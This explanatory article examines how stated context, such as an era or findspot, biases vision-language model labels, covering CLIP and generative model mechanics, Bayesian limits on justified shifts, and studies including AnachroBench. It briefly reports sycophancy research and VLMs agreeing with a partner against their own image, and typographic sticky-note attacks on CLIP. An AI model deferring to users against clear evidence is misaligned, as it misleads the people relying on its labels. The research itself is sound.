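# Context-induced bias in vision-language models: how a stated era or setting changes image labels

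## How a vision-language model labels an image, and what the bias is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text together and scores or writes text about them. Biologists use VLMs to name species in photographs, and museums use them to describe objects. Besides a question, the text given with a picture often includes stated context, such as when, where or in what setting someone took the picture or found the object. Stated context can help a model, but it can also push the model toward a label that fits the words better than the picture. Context-induced bias occurs when stated context shifts the label more than it justifies.

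In an invented example, a photograph shows a modern Asian elephant's molar on a plain table. The tooth looks much like a mammoth molar, since both have a long grinding surface crossed by ridges of enamel. Someone gives the photograph to the same model three times, with a different prompt each time.

- *"Which animal does this tooth come from?"* This is a neutral prompt, a question with no stated context. A model that can tell the two kinds of molar apart answers "Asian elephant".
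- *"Found in Ice Age gravel. Which animal does this tooth come from?"* The added words fit "mammoth" and may tip the answer that way. They are also false of this tooth, which makes them misleading context. "Mammoth" would then be a context-consistent error: a wrong label that fits the stated context.
- *"The museum café closes at five. Which animal does this tooth come from?"* The café has no bearing on the tooth, so the label should stay where it was. If it changes, extra text alone was enough to disturb the answer.

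Irrelevant text changes some answers, at least in smaller models. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) put random encyclopedia passages beside images and asked yes-or-no questions about the images. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, changed 2.6% of its answers when the passage followed the question without an introduction, and 11.6% when the prompt introduced the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image". The share of "yes" answers fell in both conditions. This kind of distortion is different from a bias toward labels that fit the text, and the illustration includes the café sentence to distinguish the two effects.

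How the gravel sentence could reach the label depends on how the model is built. There are two main designs.

### Dual-encoder models: the nearest label wins

A dual-encoder model turns an image into one vector (a list of numbers) and each candidate label into another, then picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used a batch of these pairs, raising the similarity between each image and its own text and lowering the similarity between that image and the other texts in the batch.

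To label a picture, a user writes out the candidates, for instance "a photo of an Asian elephant molar" and "a photo of a mammoth molar". The image encoder produces a vector $v$, and the text encoder produces a vector $t_k$ for each candidate $k$. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity $s_k$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

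$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_k \rVert}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The second formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and a small $\tau$ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. CLIP learned $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, with a minimum of 0.01 so that similarities were never multiplied by more than 100.

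At that cap the rule is very sensitive to small differences in similarity. The odds between two labels are $\exp((s_1 - s_2)/\tau)$, so a gap of only 0.02 in cosine similarity gives odds of about 7.4 to 1. In a made-up example, the elephant label scores 0.30 and the mammoth label 0.28, so the elephant gets 88%. The user then adds "found in Ice Age gravel" to both labels. The addition may not cancel out, because the text encoder processes each phrase as a whole and the two vectors can move by different amounts and in different directions. If the elephant label rises to 0.31 and the mammoth label to 0.32, the mammoth gets 73%.

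The image vector $v$ is the same in both runs. In a dual-encoder model, the stated context changes only the label vectors, before the model compares them with the image.

CLIP's sensitivity to the words around a label also makes it a better classifier. Radford and colleagues pointed out that the word "boxer" alone could mean an athlete or a breed of dog, and that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, uses "crane" for both the bird and the construction machine. Adding "a type of pet" to the labels helped on a dataset of cats and dogs. Wrapping each label in "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%, and combining tailored wording with averaging over many prompts raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets.

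### Generative VLMs: the picture becomes part of the prompt

A generative VLM is a language model that receives the image as tokens alongside the prompt and writes its answer. Tokens are the units a language model processes, usually words or pieces of words, each represented as a vector. A few steps convert the image into vectors too.

The model first cuts the image into small squares, or patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version of this step that most later systems build on. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, which a transformer (the type of network behind language models) treats as it would words. Google's Gemma 3, for example, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring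 patches to reduce them to 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses less, using a small network to merge each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

Next the model converts the visual features into the format of word vectors. LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, did this with a single matrix, $W$ (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). If $Z_v$ stands for the features that the vision encoder extracts from image $X_v$, the visual tokens are $H_v = W Z_v$. The language model then processes the visual tokens in the same way as the prompt's tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen 2.5 VL similarly, with patch vectors entering the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

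The model then writes the answer one token at a time. For an answer $X_a$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, Liu and colleagues give its probability as a product:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, X_{a,<i})$$

Here $X_{\text{instruct}}$ is the prompt, $X_{a,<i}$ is the part of the answer already written, and $\theta$ stands for the model's trained weights. In the illustration, "Ice Age gravel" is in $X_{\text{instruct}}$ and the tooth is in $X_v$. Both appear after the bar in the formula, which means that the next word depends on both. The formula does not rank the picture above the prompt. Training determines how much each one affects the answer.

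Without $X_v$, the model still produces an answer, which comes from its language prior, the answer it favours from the text alone. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) measures this prior by running the same model on the same text without the image. A set of such answers, with the image absent or blank, is an image-free baseline. For the gravel prompt, the baseline would probably be "mammoth", since few people write about elephant teeth in Ice Age gravel.

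A prompt can change which visual evidence decides the label, as well as adding a guess based on the words alone. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. By changing only the prompt, they moved the share of shape-based answers between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two objects. Their main example was InternVL-Chat 1.1. The prompts asked explicitly for shape or texture and stated no era or place, so they did not test context-induced bias.

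### What counts as bias

A model may be right to change its label when given context. Mammoth teeth are found in Ice Age gravel, so a palaeontologist who learned that a hard-to-identify molar came from there would also lean toward mammoth. The definition of bias therefore needs to include both the shift that occurs and the shift that the context warrants.

Wang and colleagues measure a model's preference between "yes" and "no" by what they call the decision margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The same quantity works for any pair of labels. For the tooth it is

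$$m = \log P(\text{mammoth} \mid \text{image, prompt}) - \log P(\text{elephant} \mid \text{image, prompt})$$

The margin is $m_0$ under the neutral prompt and $m_c$ with the stated context, so the context shifts it by $m_c - m_0$. A sound reasoner given the same information would shift it by $w$, which depends on how much more common mammoth teeth are in such gravel and how reliable the statement is. The bias is the excess shift, $(m_c - m_0) - w$.

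A single wrong label that fits the stated context does not establish bias, even when the context is false. The model has no independent way to check where a tooth came from, and a careful expert who heard the same false story about a badly worn molar might also say "mammoth". The case for bias is strong when the image alone is enough to identify the object but the stated context still changes the label.

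Most experiments count flips instead of computing $w$. The flip rate is the share of images, among those labelled correctly under a neutral prompt, that get a context-consistent error once context is added. If a model labels 160 of 200 teeth correctly under the neutral prompt, and 24 of those 160 become "mammoth" after the gravel sentence is added, the flip rate is 15%. Published figures with similar names are not always comparable; Wang and colleagues, for example, use "flip rate" for all changed answers, in any direction.

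Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a model's output to shift toward text or images in the input, whether or not they are relevant or true. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) showed this in five text-only models, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. A word that had appeared earlier in the prompt became more probable as an answer, even when the researchers had picked it at random. Entrainment might also make a model more likely to label the tooth as mammoth after reading "The Mammoth Hotel has a café", though the sentence holds no information about the tooth. Inferring "mammoth" from "Ice Age" requires knowledge about mammoths, whereas entrainment requires only that the word appear in the input.

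*ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to VLMs with a set of 1,500 test items, but reports no results for any model. Its most useful addition is a distinction, made possible by pictures, between two kinds of false text. The first is false of the pictured scene but plausible in general, such as a prompt that misquotes a doormat reading "welcome". The second is false everywhere, such as the claim that a doormat reduces the weight of whoever steps on it. "Found in Ice Age gravel" is the first kind, since it is false of this tooth but could be true of another. A model can't detect the error from general knowledge, so any correction must come from the picture.

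### Four effects that look similar

Several other faults of VLMs produce the same kind of wrong label, and a test that mixes them up will blame the wrong thing.

**Neutral rewording.** A model may answer "Name the species" and "Which animal is this?" differently, even though they ask for the same thing. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 kinds of prompt on ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found accuracy differences of up to 15% for some prompts and models. Some of the prompts were not neutral (one told the model to act as a careless student), so the figure overstates the effect of plain rewording. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 VLMs and found that they were less sensitive to simple rephrasing than to changes of meaning. Context-induced bias can be distinguished by its direction, since the gravel sentence gives a reason to expect "mammoth" over other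 wrong answers and neutral rewording does not.

A setting visible in the picture can bias the label. If an elephant molar is photographed on gravel, the gravel may suggest a fossil even when the question is neutral. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that railway tracks in an image strongly bias CLIP toward the labels "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the object is something else. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) neutral counting questions about altered pictures, such as a shoe logo with a fourth stripe. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), a LLaVA model recognized 62% of objects with the scene present and 71% without it, but the background helped an InternVL model. Cropping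 or masking the photograph can remove the background's influence, but not the influence of a sentence in the prompt.

**Writing inside the picture.** If a museum tag reading "Pleistocene" lies beside the tooth, the word enters through the vision encoder as pixels. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated word, such as a clock with a note that said "taxi", and offered each model the two words as labels. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% with the notes blanked out to 34% with the writing visible, below the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA 1.6 uses that CLIP model as its image encoder, and its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 98% to 58%. The 34-billion version fell only to 85%, and GPT-4o to 97%. A model can therefore resist writing in the image far better than its image encoder's score would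 suggest. Its score on sticky notes also may not predict how it handles a false sentence in the prompt.

**Old objects in modern terms.** A model may describe a sculpture from the third century BCE in the vocabulary of nineteenth-century European art without being prompted to. Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, call this cultural anachronism. They put 600 questions about Indian artifacts to ten models, and the best, GPT-5.2, answered 58.7% correctly. The models received images and questions but no information about the objects, so stated context played no part. The score also counts every wrong date or technique, including errors that come from ignorance of Indian history rather than a modern outlook. In the tooth example, the bias runs the other way, because a stated era leads the model to label a modern object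 as old.

### Who supplies context

People who routinely pair images with text are the most exposed to this bias. A field biologist notes the habitat with each photograph, a curator catalogues with the acquisition record open, and a radiologist usually reads a scan together with the reason for the referral. *New frontiers in artificial intelligence for biodiversity research and conservation* (Miao et al., 2025) lists reliance on prompt engineering among the obstacles to using multimodal language models consistently on large datasets. Industrial image checks are also exposed. An engineer who blogs as avchauzov reports that giving a VLM a description of the factory floor to help it spot idle workers made it worse at spotting them.

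In most of these settings, nobody runs the neutral prompt as well. Detecting a flip requires comparing the model's answers with and without the context, so a catalogue that stores only the answer given with context can't show whether the label flipped.

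## When a stated context should change the label

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the shift that a stated context warrants. For two competing labels it is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(M \mid I, C)}{P(E \mid I, C)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(E \mid C)}}_{\text{prior odds given the context}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(I \mid M)}{P(I \mid E)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio from the image}}$$

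Here $M$ is mammoth, $E$ is elephant, $I$ is the image and $C$ is the context. The prior odds compare how common the two kinds of tooth are in that context. The likelihood ratio compares how probable such a picture would be for each animal. Multiplying the two assumes that the context doesn't change how either kind of tooth looks, which is only roughly true because long burial can stain a tooth.

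### The size of a justified shift

In an example with invented numbers, people ask about one mammoth molar for every four elephant molars, so the prior odds of mammoth to elephant are 1:4 when no context is given. The tooth in the photograph is worn, and its appearance is only nine times as likely for an elephant molar as for a mammoth molar. The posterior odds are 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36, so the probability of mammoth is 2.7%. A reliable record then shows that the tooth came from Ice Age gravel, where mammoth teeth outnumber elephant teeth 9:1. Replacing the prior odds with 9:1 gives posterior odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, which raises the probability of mammoth to 50%.

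A sharper photograph of a better-preserved tooth might favour elephant by 999:1. The same findspot then gives odds of 9/999, or 1:111, and leaves mammoth at 0.9%. A model that answers "mammoth" with 95% probability has overshot in both cases, but by very different amounts. Natural logarithms of the odds make the two comparable:

| | Worn tooth, image 9:1 for elephant | Clear tooth, image 999:1 for elephant |
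|---|---|---|
| Probability of mammoth, neutral prompt | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| Probability of mammoth, true findspot | 50% | 0.9% |
| Shift warranted by the findspot, in log-odds | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Correct log-odds with the findspot | 0 | −4.71 |
| Log-odds of a 95% answer | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Overshoot | 2.94 | 7.65 |

For the clear tooth, an overshoot of 7.65 means the model's odds are about 2,100 times too high. The warranted shift, $w$ in the earlier definition of bias, is the same in both columns because the findspot multiplies the odds by 36 whatever the picture shows. Multiplying the odds by 36 changes the probability a great deal when the picture is ambiguous and hardly at all when it is clear.

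These figures hold only if the stated findspot is certain. If the statement has an 80% chance of being true, and the neutral prior of 0.2 applies when it is false, the prior probability of mammoth is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. For the worn tooth, the probability of mammoth then falls from 50% to 26%. A clear photograph of an elephant molar should also lower the probability that the statement is true from 80% to about a third, because elephant teeth are rare in that gravel and common elsewhere.

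For an answer that is a number, such as the year of a photograph, the same reasoning leads to a weighted average. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) uses this formula as a benchmark for models that combine text and images:

$$y = w_{\text{text}}\, y_{\text{text}} + (1 - w_{\text{text}})\, y_{\text{image}}, \qquad w_{\text{text}} = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}$$

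Each $\sigma$ is the typical error of one source. If a caption suggests 1900, give or take 10 years, and the clothes in the picture suggest 1950, give or take 20 years, the caption gets a weight of 0.8 and the best estimate is the weighted average, 1910. This average makes no sense if the caption belongs to another photograph.

### Cases where context improves labels

Location helps identify wildlife because many species that look alike live in different places. In *Geo Aware Networks for Fine Grained Recognition* (2019), adding location raised a classifier's accuracy on wildlife photographs from 70.1% to 79.0%. iNaturalist, a platform where volunteers post and identify such photographs, reported a similar gain in September 2023. Its image classifier alone put the right species first 75% of the time. Weighting the classifier's scores by how often people had recorded each species nearby raised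 this to 83%, and weighting them with a model of each species' range raised it to 87%.

Weighting species by location follows Bayes' rule, but filtering them does not, because a filter sets the prior odds of every excluded species to zero and no photograph, however clear, can then raise them. By default, iNaturalist showed users only the species it expected nearby, and this list left out the correct species 6% of the time. When a dragonfly expert checked the 223 most geographically surprising records out of 2.1 million, 197 were misidentified, but the other 26 included real finds outside the known range.

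Those systems were ordinary image classifiers. For *CrypticBio*, Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren (2025) tested whether location also helps dual-encoder models tell lookalike species apart. They took groups of lookalikes from iNaturalist's records of past misidentifications and drew 100 photographs of each species in their test sets. They then turned each photograph's coordinates into a vector, added it to the image vector, and picked the nearest species name as usual. They also tried climate data for the same coordinates. The best image-only model on most of the new test sets was a version of BioTrove-CLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on wildlife photographs:

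| Accuracy of BioTrove-CLIP (Manolache and colleagues) | Image only | With location | With climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common species (158) | 58.9% | 61.9% | 25.9% |
| Common species, recent photographs (133) | 61.6% | 64.2% | 26.1% |
| Invasive species (72) | 58.3% | 63.2% | 30.1% |
| Endangered species (37) | 45.8% | 45.2% | 33.1% |

Location helped most with invasive species. It did not help with endangered ones, possibly because the source platforms blur their coordinates to protect them from poachers. The gain also depended on the model. TaxaBind, which supplied the location encoder, rose only from 46.1% to 46.2% on common species with its own image encoder.

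The climate column shows that true and relevant context can still lead to a wrong label if the model combines it badly with the picture. The climate data came from the same coordinates, but adding the climate vector to the image vector cut accuracy by more than half. Ignoring the climate data would have kept accuracy at 58.9%. The tests also supplied location as a vector, not a sentence, so the gains show that location is useful, but not that a VLM would use "photographed in Ohio" equally well.

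Context can also help without changing which label is likelier beforehand. Knowing that a photograph is upside down says nothing about whether it shows a dog or a cat, but it may help a viewer interpret the shapes. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, built a method on this idea. CLIP first estimates the probability of each setting $z$ (such as "upside-down" or "on grass") from the image $x$. It then scores each class $y$ with each setting added to the label, and averages the results:

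$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, \hat{p}(z \mid x)$$

An and colleagues tested whether true context helped by altering ImageNet photographs in 13 ways, such as flipping or blurring them, and describing the alteration in the label. Correct descriptions raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average. Wrong descriptions raised it by 0.57 points and random strings of characters by 0.64, so about half of the gain from correct descriptions came from adding any text. Descriptions that CLIP inferred itself raised accuracy by 1.17 points, about as much as the correct ones.

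The method also made CLIP less likely to label a bird by its background. The researchers grouped photographs by type of bird (land or water) and by background, then looked at the group with the lowest accuracy. For the largest CLIP model they tested, a detailed list of backgrounds raised accuracy in that group from 45% to 61%, while average accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. For a smaller model given only "on land" and "on water", accuracy in the weakest group fell from 27% to 16%. All of this context was visible in the picture, so these experiments are about using the image better, not about trusting outside information.

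Human readers of chest X-rays also gain slightly from outside information. For *CheXthought* (2026), readers wrote down their reasoning as they interpreted scans, often with the patient's history available. On 25,666 images where at least one reader cited this context and at least one did not, those who cited it were 1.38 percentage points more accurate on average. The largest gains were often for conditions that the reason for the scan already named or strongly implied.

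### Is it reasonable to follow the user?

A user who says where a tooth came from is providing evidence, and a palaeontologist would normally believe such a note from a colleague. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring excessive agreement in language models, likewise treats a user's opinion as evidence that a rational agent should weigh. It compares a model's answers when it is given no opinion, a third party's opinion, and the same opinion from the user. Any extra shift in the answer in the last case comes from who holds the opinion.

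Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that such an update should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the answer turned out to be right. By that standard, a model reasons correctly if it gives the worn tooth a 50% chance of being a mammoth's after hearing a credible but false account of where it was found.

Their experiments also show that a model can trust a claim too little. They gave text-only factual questions to six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and added a claim that supported a different answer from the one the model had given. The claim was correct half of the time. Opus 5 adopted the claim in 21% of cases when it came from a user and in 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A model may therefore follow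 the user rarely because it rarely updates on anything, not because it is careful. In the same way, a VLM that ignored every findspot would have a flip rate of zero but would mislabel many worn mammoth teeth.

The argument from testimony justifies some shift in the label, but not an unlimited one. The user knows more about where the tooth was found, but the model has an image of it. Trusting the user's note is no reason to disregard a clear image, though models sometimes do. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work in which VLMs in a cooperative dialogue agreed with their partner against the evidence in their own image.

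Deference also makes the label less useful to the person who asked. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that people reason in a circle when they treat a chatbot's reply as independent evidence for a hypothesis that shaped the reply. Suppose a curator believes from the findspot alone that the odds favor mammoth 9:1, and the model ignores the picture and returns the same 9:1. If the curator treats this as fresh evidence, they multiply the two and get 81:1 without having learned anything new. Something similar may happen among naturalists. In a comment on iNaturalist's announcement, the user cnddb_brian doubted that anyone can reliably tell California's three species of *Pseudacris* tree frog apart by appearance, yet nearly all identifications match the published range map.

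**A request to assume the setting.** A stated context can also be read as an assumption to accept, like the opening of an exam question. "Found in Ice Age gravel" might mean "assume that this is an Ice Age tooth and name it". "Mammoth" is a good answer to that request, which is different from asking what the tooth actually is. This reading is more natural when the question itself contains the context, as in "Which Ice Age animal does this tooth come from?" That wording presupposes the era instead of asserting it. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) write in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that presuppositions introduce information as given, which makes them an effective way to embed a false claim.

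The objection is strong against tests that demand a single label after such a question. It is much weaker when the question is what the picture shows and the prompt includes the findspot as an unverified note. If a generative VLM can write a sentence, its answer can also reflect both the setting and the picture, by stating that the tooth looks like an Asian elephant's and does not fit the stated gravel. The objection doesn't apply to dual-encoder models such as CLIP, which compare vectors and cannot treat part of a label as an instruction.

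Nobody knows the true ratio of mammoth to elephant teeth among the photographs people send to a model, so any prior is a guess, and that guess can affect accuracy. In *Investigating Different Geo Priors for Image Classification*, Zhu, Lange and Hamilton combined an image classifier with a model of species' ranges that had no data for 10,500 of the species. Choosing a better default weight for those species improved accuracy by 2.4% over the baseline, while adjusting the range model added only 0.1%.

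However, an exact prior is often unnecessary. If the picture favours elephant 999:1, a 95% probability of mammoth requires prior odds of 19 × 999, or about 19,000:1, in favour of mammoth. Even if the gravel contained no elephant teeth, a 1% chance that the note is wrong would limit the prior odds to 124:1, given the neutral odds of 1:4. The probability of mammoth would then be 11%, so the 95% answer is unreasonable unless the chance of a mislabelled box is far below 1%.

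Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer another way around the problem, which checks a model against its own answers. Let $\pi_0$ be the model's log-odds for mammoth from the question alone, $s_T$ its log-odds with the text but no image, and $s_V$ its log-odds with the image but no added text. If the model treats text and image as independent evidence and gives each its full weight, its log-odds with both should be

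$$s_J = s_T + s_V - \pi_0$$

The subtraction keeps the prior from counting twice. For the worn tooth, the sum is 2.20 − 3.58 + 1.39, which is zero apart from rounding and corresponds to a probability of 50%, as before.

In October 2026 Barua and colleagues applied this rule to four small open models, on 2,765 questions that each came with an image and a contradictory passage. The rule predicted the models' combined preferences only moderately well, with an $R^2$ between 0.48 and 0.72 (1 would be perfect). Allowing different weights for text and image in each model raised the range to between 0.69 and 0.86. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave the image more weight than the text but could still follow the text, because the passages stated an answer outright and supplied stronger evidence. A model that follows the text is therefore not necessarily overweighting it. A model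 could also pass this check with beliefs that are coherent but wrong, such as that everything from gravel is a mammoth.

### Why false or irrelevant context gives the cleanest test

Testing with true context is a poor way to detect bias. If a tester adds "found in Ice Age gravel" to photographs of real mammoth teeth, a model can get every label right by repeating the era, without using the photographs.

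Irrelevant context should not change a label's odds at all, so measuring its excess effect doesn't require a prior. The closing time of the museum café does not change the odds of mammoth, so any consistent shift in the log-odds is excess, even if it improves the score. In *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), introductory text about an MRI scan accounted for most of the improvement in some smaller clinical VLMs' calibration (how well their stated probabilities match outcomes) before they had received any scan. Because an irrelevant sentence favours no particular label, it can't reveal how strongly a model leans toward labels that fit an era or a habitat.

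False context can reveal this, provided that the picture is clear enough to settle the label. The context may still warrant some shift in probability, but not enough to produce the wrong label. The test fails when the picture is unclear. If the photograph is so blurred that it favours neither animal, a sound reasoner relies on the neutral prior of 1:4 and still answers "elephant", with 80% probability. A credible gravel note then changes the answer to "mammoth", with up to 90% probability. This change would count towards the flip rate as an error caused by context, though the reasoning was sound and neither answer depended on the picture. A correct label under the neutral prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized the tooth. Stronger evidence comes from specialists who can name the animal from the photograph alone, and from an image-free baseline.

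## Experiments that state an era

The most direct test of the bias would add a false period to prompts about photographs of modern specimens, such as the elephant molar, and measure the flip rate, counting labels such as "mammoth", "fossil" or "extinct" as errors. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment in palaeontology, archaeology or biology, whether on bones, shells, seeds, leaves, animals or artefacts. It is therefore unknown how often a stated era makes VLMs, old or new, call modern specimens ancient.

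A few studies contain parts of the test. The benchmark *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) has neutral questions such as "What is the genus of the animal shown in this image?" A tester would only need to add a false period to them. In *Zero-shot large vision-language model prompting for automated bone identification*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompted a VLM to identify bones in X-rays from archaeological collections, where "ancient" would correctly describe every bone. The classifier in *Multimodal fusion of visual and morphometric features for avian bone classification* (2026) learned from modern bird bones, but it takes images and measurements and has no prompt in which to state an era.

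The closest experiment that does state an era uses whole scenes instead of specimens.

### A modern object in an old photograph

For *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) added modern objects to historical photographs and asked models whether the scene fitted a stated country and period. In one example, they added a drone to a photograph and gave the setting as France in 1870–1919. That setting is correct for the original photograph, but the drone could not have been there.

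The researchers began with 8,456 photographs from eight countries, taken between 1870 and 1929. Gemini models screened the photographs, chose a suitable object for each one from a list of 45, and drew it into the scene. The objects, such as golf carts, helicopters and traffic cones, were all invented or first widely adopted after 1930. Two annotators then checked each altered picture for size, placement and photographic style, and both had to accept it. This left 1,600 pairs of original and altered photographs.

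Each model answered two yes-or-no questions about every photograph. The first was whether the object was in the image. The second gave the country and period and asked whether the scene was "consistent with that time and place". The main score counts only the altered photographs in which the model recognized the object:

$$\text{conditional score} = \frac{\text{object recognized and scene judged inconsistent}}{\text{object recognized}}$$

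If a model detects the drone in 100 altered photographs but accepts 26 of them as scenes from the stated period, it scores 74%. The score counts only photographs in which the model detects the drone, because a model that missed it would have no basis for rejecting the scene.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues published results for 18 models, all older than the strongest models available that month. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 80.7% and GPT-4o 73.8%. The 14 open models ranged from 63.7% for CogVLM2-19B down to zero for two versions of InstructBLIP. For most countries, Llama 3.2 11B recognized the objects better than any other model, yet it scored only 22.8%. Three human evaluators, who saw a smaller set of 40 pairs per country, averaged 88.9%, so people also accept some of these scenes.

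### Do the errors lean toward the stated setting?

A low score could come from a model that accepts too many objects or from one that judges at random. To tell these apart, Park and colleagues used the same method to make 572 control pictures in which the inserted objects did belong to the period. They reported control results for the four closed models. A model with no bias toward accepting or rejecting objects would wrongly reject the controls about as often as it wrongly accepted the modern objects.

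Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two properties. Let $H$ be the share of period-appropriate objects that a model accepts and $F$ the share of modern objects that it accepts. If $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{lean} = \frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A higher $d'$ means the model tells the two kinds of picture apart better. A lean of zero means it makes both errors equally often, and a positive lean means it accepts too readily.

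| Closed models in AnachroBench | Accepts period-appropriate object | Accepts modern object | $d'$ | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 26.2% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3% | 19.3% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.5% | 7.8% | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 8.9% | 3.1 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o separated the two kinds of picture about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted scenes far more readily, and almost all of its errors favoured the stated setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more trouble telling the pictures apart and made both kinds of error at similar rates. These calculations are approximate because the modern and period-appropriate objects differ, and one kind may be easier to judge.

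The open models have no published control results, but 12 of the 14 rejected fewer than half of the altered photographs. Random guessing would reject half, so those 12 must have favoured "yes" on this question.

The stated setting is only one possible reason for this pattern. A habit of answering "yes" would also produce it, because "yes" meant "consistent" in every version of the question. A model that always answered "yes" would recognize every inserted object and then accept every scene, for a conditional score of zero. InstructBLIP scored zero, but it did not always answer "yes", since in most pairs it correctly denied that the object was in the original photograph. It may still have tended to answer "yes" to questions about consistency.

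Older models have shown similar tendencies. *CODIS* (2024) tested GPT-4V, Gemini, mPLUG-Owl-2 and LLaVA-1.5-13B on 88 questions whose answers depended on added context. Paired answers such as "morning" and "afternoon" were correct equally often, but the models chose one answer in a pair more often than the other. The questions covered time of day and other everyday matters, not historical periods.

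A third possible reason is that the streets, clothes and buildings in the rest of the photograph are from the stated period. A model that judges the scene by its overall look would accept it even if the prompt named no period. AnachroBench can't separate this effect from the effect of naming the period because it has no neutral prompt, such as "When was this photograph taken?" Its results therefore can't be converted into a flip rate.

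### Missing knowledge or ignored evidence

A model can reliably reject a traffic cone in a street scene from 1905 only if it has learned roughly when traffic cones appeared. Many of the errors may come from gaps in this knowledge. Averaged over the 18 models, the conditional score was 59.9% for helicopters but 20.1% for traffic cones and 10.3% for frisbees. The models recognized helicopters and traffic cones about equally well, so recognition ability doesn't explain the difference between those two scores. An ordinary-looking object with an obscure date of invention gives a model little basis for contradicting the prompt.

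Park and colleagues examined this more closely with six models and 84 hard pairs. For each pair, all six models had recognized the object and accepted the original photograph, but at least four had also accepted the altered one. The researchers then asked each model for its judgement, its evidence and a one-sentence reason. The models mentioned the inserted object in 165 of their 175 correct answers, but in only 28 of their 329 wrong ones. This suggests that they often didn't consider the object when judging, but it isn't proof, because a model that has answered "yes" may list only the evidence that supports "yes".

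In a second test on the same pairs, the researchers added a note giving the object's name and when people invented or adopted it. The note accompanied both photographs, so a model couldn't succeed by answering "no" whenever it saw a note. With the note, GPT-4o judged both photographs correctly in 92.9% of pairs, up from 10.7%, and both Gemini models exceeded 91%. The smaller models gained much less. InternVL3.5-14B rose from 7.1% to 19.0%, Llama 3.2 11B stayed at 4.8%, and CogVLM2-19B fell from 4.8% to 1.2%.

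A one-line note giving GPT-4o a reason to reject the stated setting corrected most of its wrong acceptances. The note both supplied a date and drew attention to the object, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o lacked the date or had learned it but didn't apply it. The 84 pairs are a selection of failures, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

### Changing the wording

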